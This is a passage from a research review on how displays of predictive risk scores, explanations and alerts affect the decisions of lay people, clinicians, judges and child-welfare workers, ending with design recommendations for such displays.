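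In the third experiment, 1,000 people priced all twelve flats before they heard about the model, so they could not learn its rule first. They then saw its predictions and revised their prices. Showing the coefficients no longer made people worse at correcting the model. This result fits every explanation so far, because people had already looked at the layout, the screen showed their own price instead of their guess about the model, and they had set that price without knowing the coefficients. The practice round was also shorter. Staff who use the same model every day would already know how it behaves, so asking them to judge first might protect them less than it did these participants.

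The fourth experiment is the best test of the overload explanation. It had 800 participants and used only the two-fact model, and participants no longer had to guess the model's prediction. Two of the flats had one bedroom and three bathrooms. Half of the participants saw a red message above these flats that pointed out the unusual combination, with a request to take it into account. The table shows whether people who saw the coefficients corrected the model less than people who did not.

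| Odd flat | Model's price | Without the message | With the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 726 square feet | $1,516,000 | Corrected it less (p < 0.001) | No difference (p = 0.996) |
| 350 square feet | $1,140,000 | Corrected it less (p < 0.001) | No significant difference (p = 0.10) |

Nobody in this experiment made a guess about the model's prediction, so anchoring on a guess can't explain the results when no message was shown. Anchoring may have added to the effect in the first two experiments.

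Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that the message removed the harm from showing the coefficients. However, they tested the effect of the coefficients separately with and without the message, and did not report whether the two effects differed. The published t-values allow a rough test if the standard errors were about equal, as the similar group sizes suggest. The difference is (3.65 − 0.00) ÷ √2, or 2.6 standard errors (p ≈ 0.01), for the larger flat, and (3.51 − 1.64) ÷ √2, or 1.3 standard errors (p ≈ 0.19), for the smaller one. The message therefore probably reduced the harm for the larger flat, but the evidence for the smaller flat is weak, even though its layout was odder.

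The message clearly improved people's estimates for both flats. But it would have helped both people who had overlooked the layout and people who had noticed it but trusted the model anyway, so the improvement doesn't show that overload caused the harm. The evidence for the harm itself is stronger, since it appeared in three of the four experiments.

### Flags for unusual cases

The researchers knew which flats were unusual because they had chosen them. An agency would have to find its unusual cases automatically, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest training a second model to do this. That model would also make mistakes. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 cases are unusual in a way that misleads the risk model. If the second model catches 18 of them and also flags 5% of the other 980, staff will see 67 flags, of which 49 are false.

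That could still be worthwhile, because staff would need to look harder at only 67 cases instead of 1,000 and would catch most of the ones that matter. The flag would work best if it named the unusual feature, as the red message did, because people could quickly judge whether that feature mattered. But the participants saw the message only twice, and it was right both times. People who see a flag every day and find it wrong three times out of four may stop reading it.

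### Explanations that are easy to check

More explanation does not always make people worse at catching errors. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the benefit of checking an AI's answer against the effort. Their idea can be written as a simple rule. Checking is worthwhile when

chance that the AI is wrong × benefit of catching the error > effort of checking

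If an AI is wrong in 20% of cases and catching an error earns 50 cents, checking a case is worth at most 10 cents of effort. An explanation reduces over-reliance only if it makes checking easier, which it probably did not do in many earlier experiments. For instance, when an AI answers a question about a passage, reading its explanation can take as much effort as reading the passage.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this in five studies with 731 people, who had to find the exit of a maze with a simulated AI's help. People who had explanations accepted wrong answers as often as people who had only the answers on easy mazes, but less often on harder ones. Over-reliance also fell when the explanations were easier to understand and when correct answers earned more money. Beck and colleagues likewise found that people accepted more errors when rejecting one meant extra work, although bonuses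 had no consistent effect.

Explanations are unusually useful for a maze, because a person can confirm the answer by following the route to the exit. A pricing model's coefficients let a buyer check how it arrived at $1,516,000, but not whether anyone would pay that much. A list of the factors behind a risk score has the same limitation. The list is valuable for finding a conviction that belongs to someone else, but a probation officer can't use it to check whether people with this record have a 20% risk.

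Explanations can also lead people to accept recommendations they should reject. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI* cites an experiment with more than 1,500 people in which those who saw an explanation for each recommendation were more likely to accept it, even when it was wrong.

That review, *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), also describes a 60-person study in which meaningless explanations made it harder for participants to judge how well a system performed.

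Simpler explanations do not fully solve the problem. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people four kinds of explanation and asked what each one did and did not reveal about a model. People drew the most unsupported conclusions from the kinds they understood best, such as a ranking of the most important factors. People who misread an explanation also tended to be too confident in their reading.

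Some people do benefit from more detail. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019), 124 students without AI training watched an AI play a simple strategy game. Those who saw two kinds of explanation described its strategy significantly better than those who saw none. Similarly, coefficients helped people predict the model in the apartment experiments, but people who understand a model may still not know when it is wrong. In *The Grammar of Interactive Explanatory Model Analysis* (Baniecki, Parzych and Biecek, 2020), machine-learning experts made more accurate decisions as they saw successive explanations. Experts may cope with more detail than lay people, and seeing it in stages may help, but looking at the same case again could also have improved their answers.

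### Measuring mental effort

Recent studies have measured mental effort, which the apartment experiments did not. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), a study of a decision aid for breast cancer, short and visually clear explanations showed the most promise for reducing mental load, while the most detailed version increased mental demand. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) used the NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire for rating how demanding a task was. Average ratings of mental demand fell from 64 to 59 with explanations written as rules and from 66 to 60 with visual ones. People did the task without explanations first, so practice may account for some of the drop.

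Ratings like these can be misleading. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) found that reading code felt easier to people when they had AI help, but their measured mental load increased. The increase was about the same for short and long pieces of code, so the AI does not seem to have made the code itself easier to process. Load probably rose because people had to compare the AI's explanation with their own as well as understand the code. It stayed high in a later quiz without the AI, perhaps because they had not worked the code out for themselves.

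A display that takes more effort to use is not necessarily worse, since checking an answer takes more effort than accepting it. To show overload, researchers would need to find that added detail increases people's effort and makes their decisions worse. They would also need to know whether people looked at the detail, because unread detail neither causes overload nor helps anyone find errors. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) started from the assumption that participants would read every explanation closely, and found that they did not.

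### How many alerts for each real case

Hospital models can overload staff even with short messages, because they score every patient repeatedly and interrupt someone whenever a score passes a cut-off. One of the most common is the Epic Sepsis Model, which estimates the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It gives each patient a new score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. The model is sold by Epic Systems, a maker of electronic health records, and 731 hospitals were using its second version by August 2025.

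*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated this version on 227,091 visits to four American health systems. About 3.3% of the visits involved sepsis. For each health system, the researchers chose the cut-off that would flag 60% of sepsis patients before they developed it. The table shows how many scores above the cut-off the staff would have to deal with for each one followed by sepsis within the stated time.

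| Health system | Cut-off score | Within 4 hours | Within 12 hours | During the stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 69 | 35 | 8 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 60 | 26 | 4 |
| Emory Healthcare | 37 | 24 | 22 | 7 |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 43 | 21 | 4 |

What a label means again depends heavily on the period it covers. In Michigan, 68 of 69 alerts are false if nurses take them as warnings about the next four hours, and seven of eight are false if they take them as warnings about the whole stay.

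Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the same model on 31,951 stays in three hospitals around Boston, without showing staff the scores. With a cut-off of 25, it flagged 62% of patients who developed sepsis and 12.4% of those who did not. Out of 1,000 patients, about 33 would develop sepsis, and the model would flag 20 of them along with 120 of the other 967, or six false alerts for each true one. The likelihood ratio is 5 (62 ÷ 12.4), within the range Pollanen gives for criminal-justice tools. Like a violence flag, a sepsis flag is usually wrong because the outcome is rare.

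Tuttle and colleagues found 24 false alerts for each true one when they judged predictions throughout the stay instead of one per patient. A patient who stays for a week gets 672 scores, and each could trigger a false alert. The per-patient count is a better guide if staff examine someone once and then keep watch, but the 24-to-1 ratio is closer to what they experience if they have to respond to every alert.

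Even 35 alerts for each real case may be worth answering if the warning leads to earlier treatment, because between 7 and 12% of the patients with sepsis in the study by Wong and colleagues died in hospital. If each alert takes two minutes to check, finding one case takes 70 minutes of staff time.

Sepsis alerts seem to speed up treatment. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 review, describes a randomised study of 598 emergency patients with sepsis. A warning flag combined with an automatic message to a pharmacist cut the median wait for antibiotics from 3.0 to 2.3 hours. In a Thai trial, alerts raised the share of patients who got antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%. *From AUC to Action* (Kshatri, 2026) cites an analysis of 22 studies in which sepsis alerts were associated with a 19% lower risk of death. This association is weaker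 evidence than the randomised results, because hospitals that introduce alerts may also improve their care in other ways.

### Why staff dismiss alerts

*Alert fatigue* occurs when people see so many alerts that they stop responding properly. The usual evidence for it is the override rate, the share of alerts that staff dismiss without following their advice. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites override rates from 49 to 96% for earlier alert systems.

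An override rate alone can't show alert fatigue. If only one of 25 sepsis alerts is real, a doctor who acts on it and dismisses the other 24 has made no mistakes but has an override rate of 96%. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, a 2026 review, gives other good reasons for an override, such as a duplicate message or an exception the clinician already knows about. Fatigue is a problem when people also dismiss true alerts.

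That could happen because, under the rule for when checking is worthwhile, the expected benefit of checking an alert falls as the share of true alerts falls. A person who has to answer every alert may then decide that none is worth the effort. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* cites a large health system where 53,106 pop-up alerts a month took up about 71 hours of staff time on its wards. The average was less than five seconds per alert, which is a small loss of time but leaves staff little chance to notice when an alert is real.

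Ancker and colleagues compared two explanations of alert fatigue. One is *cognitive overload*, in which people get too many alerts to pick out the useful ones. The other is *desensitisation*, in which people respond less to an alert the longer they have been seeing it. A hospital should remove uninformative alerts if the cause is overload, but could change how an old alert looks if the cause is desensitisation.

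One study used records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York between 2010 and 2013. A typical clinician got more than 4,000 reminders a year about care such as vaccinations and accepted 19% of them. Clinicians also typically got about 1,000 alerts a year about drug interactions and allergies, and fewer than 1% led to a change. More than a quarter of the reminders repeated one the clinician had already seen for the same patient that year.

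Each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% lower chance that a clinician would accept any given reminder, and each five-point rise in the percentage of repeats was associated with a 10% lower chance. If the first association is causal, adding reminders can reduce the total number accepted. For example, a clinician who gets three reminders per visit and accepts 20% of them would accept an average of 0.6 per visit. With four reminders, the acceptance rate would fall to 14%, or 0.56 per visit, and with five it would fall to 9.8%, or 0.49 per visit.

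The causation could also run the other way, because a vaccination reminder can return at the next visit if nobody has acted on it. Clinicians who ignore reminders will therefore see more of them, and more repeats. Other results also don't fit a simple account of overload. Clinicians with more patients were no less likely to accept reminders, and those who got more drug alerts per visit were more likely to accept drug alerts.

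The evidence that repeated alerts desensitise people is also mixed. Responses to six newly introduced reminders did not decline steadily over the following months. But Ancker and colleagues cite another study in which the response rate to an alert about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

The timing of alerts also matters. Doctors interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, a 2026 study in Australia, said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared as they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it for another purpose. Most of the reminders in the New York clinics appeared at that point, so a low acceptance rate there may partly reflect bad timing.

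### Reducing the number of alerts

A hospital can mute an alert for some hours after it first appears. Wong and colleagues calculated that muting the sepsis model for eight hours after each alert would greatly reduce the number of alerts, although most of those remaining would still be false. Tuttle and colleagues found that muting made the model worse at separating patients who were about to develop sepsis from the rest. Its score fell from 0.62 to 0.53, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

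They suspect that muting repeat alerts after an early false one removes later alerts that would have been true. Suppose a patient's score passes the cut-off at 8 in the morning and again at 2 in the afternoon, and sepsis develops at 8 in the evening. The test counts an alert as true only if sepsis follows within eight hours, so the morning alert is false, and the afternoon alert would have been true but is muted. The loss might be smaller than the statistic implies, because a doctor who examined the patient in the morning might already be watching closely. A hospital could also let a muted alert return if the score rises sharply.

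Other hospitals have removed whole types of alert. Valley Children's cut the time its staff spent on alerts by 55% without any change in what they ordered for patients, according to the Children's Hospital Association's *How One Hospital Reduced EMR Alerts by 52%* (2026). In *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts*, 81% of the doctors surveyed felt overwhelmed by the number of alerts and 55% admitted dismissing some unread. Their hospital then removed two types of prescription alert, which had produced about 13,000 alerts a month, and prescribing did not change significantly.

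These before-and-after comparisons are good evidence that the hospitals could do without the alerts they removed, but much weaker evidence that staff now pay more attention to the rest. If fewer alerts had made doctors more responsive to the remaining ones, some of their orders or prescriptions should have changed. To test this, a hospital could remove the low-value alerts for a random half of its staff and compare how often each half responds to the true alerts that remain.

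A more accurate model reduces false alerts without hiding true ones. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* used data from 362,926 hospital visits to compare six scores for predicting whether a patient's condition will suddenly get worse. One was the Epic Deterioration Index, an AI score that hundreds of hospitals use. At the moderate- and high-risk cut-offs, the share of alerts that were true was at least 20% higher for NEWS, which staff can add up without a computer, than for the Epic index. For eCART, the best AI score, it was more than 60% higher than for the Epic index. A hospital with too many false alerts should therefore compare models before muting alerts.

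A well-chosen interruption can still change what doctors do. *Implementation of an interruptive electronic health record alert improves optimal antibiotic prescribing* (2026) tested a single alert about antibiotics for bacterial sinusitis. The share of patients who got the best antibiotic treatment rose from 7% when the alert ran silently in the background to 30% once doctors could see it. Doctors took a median of seven seconds to respond. The researchers did not assign the alert at random, but a general improvement in care is unlikely to explain the result, because the share of patients who got supportive care for their sinusitis rose only from 66% to 71%.

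## Whether the effects hold for professionals making real decisions

Most of the experiments described so far used written cases in which nobody could come to harm, and many of the participants were lay people. Judges and caseworkers have training, know things about a case that the model does not, and have to answer for bad results. They may use the same tool thousands of times. Judges also never learn how the people they detain would have behaved if released. Some of these differences should weaken the effect of a displayed score, but others could strengthen it. A judge with a few minutes per case may rely on a score more than a paid participant does.

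### Six cases in Pennsylvania

In 2010 Pennsylvania's legislature ordered the state's sentencing commission to adopt a risk tool for judges. The commission tested several ways of displaying the tool before introducing it. *Communicating Risk Information at Criminal Sentencing in Pennsylvania* (Ruback, Kempinen and colleagues, 2016) reports a survey of people who work in the criminal courts of four counties. The 200 respondents were 24 judges, 57 prosecutors, 30 public defenders, 73 probation officers and 16 others. Only 21% of the people who received the invitation completed the survey, so the respondents may have been unusually interested in the subject.

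Participants read one-page summaries of six real cases. For each, they estimated the chance of an arrest within three years by choosing one of ten bands, such as 60 to 70%. They then saw the offender's score on a scale from 0 to 14, together with the rearrest rate for every score. Finally, they estimated the chance again and chose a sentence.

Participants changed only 45% of their estimates (521 of 1,164), and 13% of them changed none. The table shows the averages for each case.

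| Case | Estimate before | Rearrest rate for the score | Estimate after | Estimates changed | Chose prison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burglary 1 | 72.0% | 69% | 73.5% | 39% | 78% |
| Burglary 2 | 63.7% | 47% | 61.2% | 42% | 53% |
| Theft 1 | 34.9% | 26% | 31.4% | 41% | 28% |
| Theft 2 | 75.8% | 69% | 76.7% | 33% | 76% |
| Drugs 1 | 47.6% | 33% | 44.6% | 50% | 34% |
| Drugs 2 | 63.7% | 26% | 50.1% | 63% | 29% |

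The 45% slightly understates the score's influence. Someone who moved from 62% to 68% stayed in the same band, so the survey recorded no change. People also had little reason to change an estimate that was already close to the displayed rate, as the average estimate was in the first burglary and the second theft.

The second drug case is the most informative because the gap was largest. The average estimate fell by 13.6 points out of a possible 37.7. This is a group-level weight of 0.36, slightly above the average of about 0.3 that Rosbach and colleagues cite for advice in general. The group-level weight combines people who ignored the score with people who changed their estimates a lot. If those who changed their estimates started from the same average as everyone else, they moved by about 22 points, a weight of 0.57. In the second burglary case and the first drug case, the group-level weights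 were only 0.15 and 0.21.

The estimates would probably have been more accurate if participants had moved them further toward the displayed rate, since the first estimates were above that rate in all six cases. But participants could see facts that the tool did not use, such as employment and mental health, and these six offenders may have been riskier than others with the same scores. The study also had no group that judged each case twice without a score, so some of the changes may have come from answering the question again.

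The sentences followed the displayed rates more closely than they followed participants' own estimates. The first theft and the second drug case had the same displayed rate, 26%, and nearly the same share of participants chose prison (28% and 29%), although participants' final risk estimates were 31% and 50%. This could mean that the score influenced sentences more than stated beliefs. The evidence is weak because there were only six cases, nobody chose a sentence without seeing a score, and the score depends on criminal record and the seriousness of the offence, which affect sentences anyway.

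One group of participants saw only the offender's total score, a second also saw where the points came from, and a third saw the full scoring table. The amount of detail had no detectable effect on their estimates, but with about 67 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest effect.

Participants saw the rearrest rates in either a table or a bar graph. Their estimates differed by format only for the two burglaries, where people who saw the graph gave a higher estimate in one case and a lower one in the other. The averages include estimates that people made before they saw the score for the case, so the difference may well be chance.

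People still had clear preferences. When they ranked the six displays from 1 (worst) to 6 (best), the full scoring table with a graph averaged 4.9 and the bare score with a table averaged 2.4. They also ranked graphs above tables at every level of detail, though they reported slightly more satisfaction with the tables. If an agency asked its staff to choose a display, they would probably pick the most detailed one, but it would be unlikely to change their estimates.

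Ruback and colleagues suggest four reasons why the score had so little influence. Participants knew the cases were an exercise, they may not have understood the score, they may have trusted their own expertise more, or they may have thought the score added nothing to the facts they had read. Misunderstanding is the least likely reason, since the clear changes were all towards the displayed rate. Thinking the score added nothing would have been a mistake, because knowing someone's age and record is different from knowing how often people with that age and record are arrested again.

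The study can't show what judges do with real defendants. Pruss reports in *Algorithmic Fairness in Practice* that Pennsylvania's courts began using a risk tool at sentencing in July 2020.

### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, created something close to an experiment on how altered scores affect decisions in real cases. Workers at the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016 they have had a tool that scores each child's risk of being removed from home and of being reported to the hotline again. The screen displays the highest of these scores, on a scale from 1 to 20. If any child scores 18 or more for removal, the screen also displays a "mandatory" flag, and a worker who doesn't want an investigation needs a supervisor's approval.

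The fault made the database return zeros for some of the tool's inputs, so the screen often displayed the wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, worked out the scores workers should have seen during the first 17 months. Workers overrode 34% of all mandatory flags and 43% of those caused by the fault.

Workers also noticed many cases whose scores were too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, but only about 30% of the others. These choices look well founded, because more than half of the investigated families whose scores were too low went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the other investigated families in that range.

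If the displayed score had determined what workers did, they would have treated reports with the same displayed score alike. The results are therefore good evidence against the strongest version of anchoring, in which people adopt the number on the screen, but they don't rule out a weaker influence. A worker who moved halfway towards a wrong score would still treat a serious report differently from a minor one.

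Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova reached a more cautious conclusion in the later version of *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, which reanalysed the fault with a different sample. They found that the facts of a case partly predicted the size of the error in its score, so families with wrong scores may have differed from other families in their actual risk.

This makes it impossible to calculate an anchoring index. Among reports with the same correct score, the odds of an investigation were about 1.7 times as high when the displayed score was too low as when it was right. A pull towards the displayed number would have lowered these odds, so these families were probably in more danger than their correct scores indicated. When the displayed score was too high, the odds were about 1.2 times as high as when it was right. That could reflect a small pull, but investigators were no less likely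 to find that these families needed help.

The errors were common but mostly small. According to the later analysis, the screen showed the right score for only 22% of 10,946 reports, but 10% of the scores were wrong by more than 5 points. The errors affected the mandatory flags more. Of the 2,849 reports that should have had one, 1,958 (69%) did not, yet workers investigated these as often as the ones that were correctly flagged.

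Only 41 reports were wrongly flagged. With so few cases, the 43% override rate has a margin of error of about 15 points either way, so the true rate may be no higher than the 34% for all flags. Workers investigated wrongly flagged reports more often than unflagged ones, and those investigations tended to lead to services less often than in similar cases. Fogliato and colleagues take this as a hint of over-reliance. The evidence that workers resisted scores that were too low is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they resisted false alarms.

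The workers had advantages that most participants in experiments lack. They had spoken to the caller and could open the records the tool drew on, so they could find a family's history even when the software had counted it as zero. Many had learned the job before the tool existed, and newer staff may not check as well. The score also came without an explanation. A list of the facts behind it might have exposed the fault, but De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that workers might have trusted the list and stopped opening the records.

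Workers took the tool into account. In the first analysis, the overall share of reports they investigated stayed at about 45%, but the share for reports that deserved a mandatory flag rose from 58% to 71%. Their judgement also limited the difference between racial groups. In the later analysis, they investigated 62% of reports involving Black children and 53% of the others, the same 9-point gap as before the tool. If the county had automatically investigated the reports with the highest displayed scores, the gap would have been 15 points.

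### Opposite effects on rich and poor defendants

A score can change professionals' decisions without changing the average decision. In *Impact of risk assessment on judges' fairness in sentencing relatively poor defendants*, Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2020) asked 340 judges with sentencing experience to choose probation, jail or prison for one defendant in a written case. They varied only whether the defendant was relatively poor or affluent and whether the case included risk information. The risk information made judges less likely to imprison the affluent defendant and more likely to imprison the poor one.

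The researchers think that asking judges to focus on risk may change how they think about poverty. A judge considering blame may see a hard life as a reason for leniency, while one predicting whether the defendant will reoffend may see unemployment as a reason to expect another crime. Green and Chen similarly found that a score can change how lay people weigh risk against other aims.

The result needs replication. The researchers had tentatively expected risk information to have the same effect whatever the defendant's wealth, and each judge saw only one version of a single case. With about 85 judges in each group, the two opposite shifts would have to add up to roughly 20 points to be statistically significant, and small studies that find a significant effect tend to overstate it. But if such opposite shifts are common, a court that introduced a tool could see no change in its overall imprisonment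 rate and miss a considerable change in who was going to prison.

### Citing a score when it helps

Judges can use a score to defend a decision as well as to reach one. For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2024) interviewed 27 judges who handle pretrial hearings in four large American courts and observed one of the courts for 50 hours. Hearings typically lasted about five minutes. Judges relied on scores when they were short of time or expected criticism, and set them aside when a score conflicted with their own view of the case.

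One judge rejected a high score for a 62-year-old accused of having a tenth of a gram of crack, because the score came from a long criminal record. In a hearing that Esthappan observed, the same judge detained a man with a low score because he had carried a high-capacity magazine. Another judge admitted to citing scores to justify releasing someone the victim wanted locked up. Judges who disagreed with a score in court often began with "despite" and then gave a brief moral assessment of the case.

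These interviews fit Albright's explanation that a recommendation to release protects a judge from blame. They also show its limits, because a judge who is harsher than the score does not suffer politically. Several judges said they feared news coverage if someone they released hurt another person, and one court had a name for this, taken from the local newspaper.

Esthappan concludes that selective use mainly helps judges justify harsh decisions. The evidence that judges use scores selectively is stronger than the evidence that they do so mainly to justify harshness, since two of the examples above are of leniency. The study relied mostly on what judges said about themselves and did not measure how scores affected release. In an earlier national survey that Esthappan cites, 79% of judges said they always or often made decisions consistent with the tool's recommendations. Court records suggest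 that many judges follow the recommendations less often than the survey indicates.

### When overrides help

Selective use would be good if judges overrode the tool mainly when it was wrong. This is hard to check because courts observe misconduct only among the defendants judges release. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, overcame this problem using 37,855 bail cases in a large mid-Atlantic city. The court assigned the cases roughly at random to 62 judges, who by law could consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court or be arrested.

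Suppose the algorithm would release everyone with a score below some cut-off. Some judges release 85% of those people, others 90% or 95%. Because the judges have similar defendants, the researchers can plot misconduct against release rates and extend the trend to 100%. This estimates how much misconduct there would be if the algorithm decided. They then compare each judge with an algorithm that releases the same share of defendants, so that leniency alone doesn't make a judge look bad.

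Judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain, or 18% overall. The tool still influenced them, since release rates fell by about 14 percentage points where the recommendation changed from release to detention. But 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. Misconduct was on average 2.4 percentage points higher than under the algorithm, an increase of 15%.

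The display may be part of the reason. Judges usually decided before the hearing, using a report with two scores, a recommendation and the facts behind the scores. The report also contained facts that the algorithm ignored, such as homelessness, an out-of-state address or an officer's note that the defendant might threaten a witness. The less accurate judges gave too much weight to out-of-state addresses and too little to the officers' notes. They also detained more low-risk defendants after handling a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a violent crime while on release.

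Removing every extra fact from the report might help these judges but would probably hurt the best ones, whose advantage seems to come from using such facts well. The two groups had similar years of experience, so judges do not learn which facts matter from experience alone. One reason may be that judges can see only whether the people they release come back to court. A judge who detains people for having an out-of-state address never finds out how many of them would have returned.

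These judges did much worse when they overrode the scores than the hotline workers seem to have done. This is probably because the hotline's scores were often wrong due to missing facts that workers could look up. The bail scores did not have this problem, so a judge could improve on them only by using relevant information that the tool lacked. Professionals may therefore be better at catching a faulty model's errors than at improving on a model that works.

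*What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, a 2024 report by Anwar, Engberg and colleagues at the research institute RAND, found little benefit from overriding recommendations to release defendants. About 15% of judges followed these recommendations less than 40% of the time, while 22% followed them more than 70% of the time. Judges who often followed them released more than three times as many defendants as judges who rarely did, but reoffending rates did not differ between the defendants assigned to the two groups. Racial gaps in detention were also smaller among judges who followed the tool more.

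### Small average effects in court

*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), the broadest recent assessment, reviews research on risk tools in criminal courts and concludes that they have had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions so far. The reviewers did not search the literature exhaustively, and most of the studies come from the United States.

The first randomised trial in a working court covered 1,891 cases and tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a pretrial risk score. Judges who received the PSA followed its recommendations 70% of the time, but they made about as many mistakes as judges without it. The 70% figure is a poor measure of the PSA's influence, because it includes cases where the PSA recommended release and the judge would have released the person anyway.

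The trial rules out a large improvement but not a small one. If half the cases had the PSA and about 30% of defendants had the measured outcome, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 6 percentage points. It would usually have missed an effect as small as the 2.4 points that Angelova and colleagues found. The recommendations may also have been poor. A later analysis suggests that they were unnecessarily harsh about cash bail and that judges deciding alone made fewer errors than the recommendations would have, so following the recommendations more often might have made decisions worse.

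Studies without random assignment suggest somewhat larger effects. A 2019 analysis of 22 such studies found that the odds of incarceration were 37% lower with a risk tool. That would lower an incarceration rate of 50% to 39%, though the review calls the reduction small. More than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, which is a reason to doubt the estimate.

Repeated use does not seem to make judges more dependent on the tools. The review cites evidence that sentencing recommendations in Virginia became less influential over time. Esthappan cites a study of Kentucky in which judges' use of risk assessments rose sharply and then fell as officials' support for the tool weakened. A short study of a new display may therefore overestimate its lasting effect.

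### The display, the judges or the rules

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi leave open why the effects have been so weak. The display is probably not the main reason. Courts often show judges a label or score without a rate, and juvenile-court officials took "high risk" to mean anything from 0 to 81%, so some displays surely convey very little. But the participants in Pennsylvania saw the exact rearrest rate for each score and still left more than half of their estimates unchanged. Adding detail or a graph made little or no difference.

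Differences between judges matter more. In the RAND study, some judges followed release recommendations less than 40% of the time and others more than 70%. Judges' age, area and earlier occupation helped predict how often they followed the tool, but half of the variation remained unexplained. A court that redesigned its display without looking at this variation could easily miss the judges whose decisions most needed to change.

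The rules can also affect decisions. Albright estimates that Kentucky's recommendation against money bail increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40% in borderline cases. The hotline's requirement for a supervisor's approval is a less convincing example, because workers investigated high-risk reports just as often when the fault had removed the flag and no approval was necessary.

Some of the weak effects arise because the law gives judges aims that the tool does not measure. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) calculated that if Virginia's judges had fully followed the state's sentencing tool, the largest change would have been a relative increase in the incarceration of defendants under 23. Youth raises the predicted risk of another crime, but many judges also consider it a reason for mercy, so a judge who gives a 20-year-old a lighter sentence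 than the tool recommends may still have understood the score.

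## Designing a display and testing it

Designing a display from this evidence involves eight choices, and it helps to make them in order because the early ones limit the later ones. A recommendation counts as *tested* if a study compared it with an alternative, *inferred* if it follows from evidence about something related, and *opinion* if experts recommend it without either kind of evidence. Most studies changed one feature at a time, so even a display made entirely of tested features needs to be tested as a whole.

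### Eight choices in order

**1. Identifying the decision (opinion).** *Fixing the Leaky Pipe* (Spencer, Absolom and colleagues, 2023) reports on a workshop of 23 specialists about prediction models in cancer care. It recommends identifying the decision, and who makes it, before building the model. Developers then know when the score has to arrive, since a prediction is no use to a doctor who has already chosen the treatment.

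Naming the decision also means checking which options decision-makers have. Virginia's sentencing tool identifies low-risk offenders for alternatives to prison. Garrett and Monahan (2020), in *Judging Risk*, found that only 42% of the offenders it rated low risk in 2016 received an alternative sentence. Most of the judges they surveyed said their area lacked adequate alternatives, a shortage that a clearer display would not fix.

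**2. A display should state the outcome, the period and the group (inferred).** Trevena and colleagues advise designers of patient decision aids to write "Every year 10% of those with pre-diabetes will develop diabetes" instead of "The chance of developing diabetes is 10%". Court staff probably need the same details, since juvenile-court officials read a risk label on its own as a general measure of trouble.

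The figures should come from local cases. When Kappen and colleagues checked their nausea model on their own hospital's patients, its predictions were too extreme. The calibration slope, which is 1 for a well-calibrated model, was 0.57. If the slope was the only error, a displayed risk of 80% would have corresponded to an actual risk of about 69%, and a displayed 20% to about 31%. They corrected the model before using it.

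**3. One number and a comparison (partly tested).** A percentage and a rate out of 100 work about equally well, but tests on lay readers suggest avoiding "1 in 5". Trevena and colleagues found no advantage in showing a percentage and a rate together. They also warn that relative figures, such as "30% lower risk", make differences seem larger than absolute figures do, and are harder to understand. The display should therefore show the base rate next to the person's risk instead of a phrase such as "twice the average". Adding the base rate is an inference, and the second number might also act as an anchor.

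**4. Categories and their ranges (inferred).** A category is worth using if it leads to a set response, such as a level of supervision. The display should print the category's range, because otherwise readers have to guess what it means. Garrett and Monahan add that a public process should set the cut-offs. This is an opinion, but a reasonable one, because choosing a cut-off is a value judgement.

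This advice conflicts with judges' preference for categories. In a survey that Garrett and Monahan cite, judges found categories more persuasive as evidence than percentages or frequencies. Categories may be easier to use, or "high risk" may sound more certain than the number behind it.

**5. When the score appears (tested, with conflicting results).** The easiest option is to show the facts of the case first and the score below them. Asking for a judgement before showing the score improved lay people's predictions in one study but not in another. It also takes time, so it mainly suits agencies that will use the record of first judgements.

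**6. Whether to recommend an action (tested).** The Kentucky bail study is good evidence that a recommendation changes professionals' decisions. But people also follow recommendations from a biased model, so an agency should recommend an action only if an accountable body has chosen the threshold and someone has checked the effects on different groups.

Staff also need an easy way to disagree. Garrett and Monahan suggest a drop-down menu of common reasons, such as the lack of a suitable local programme, which would let an agency count how often staff give each one. The menu should also appear when someone agrees, so that disagreeing takes no more work than agreeing.

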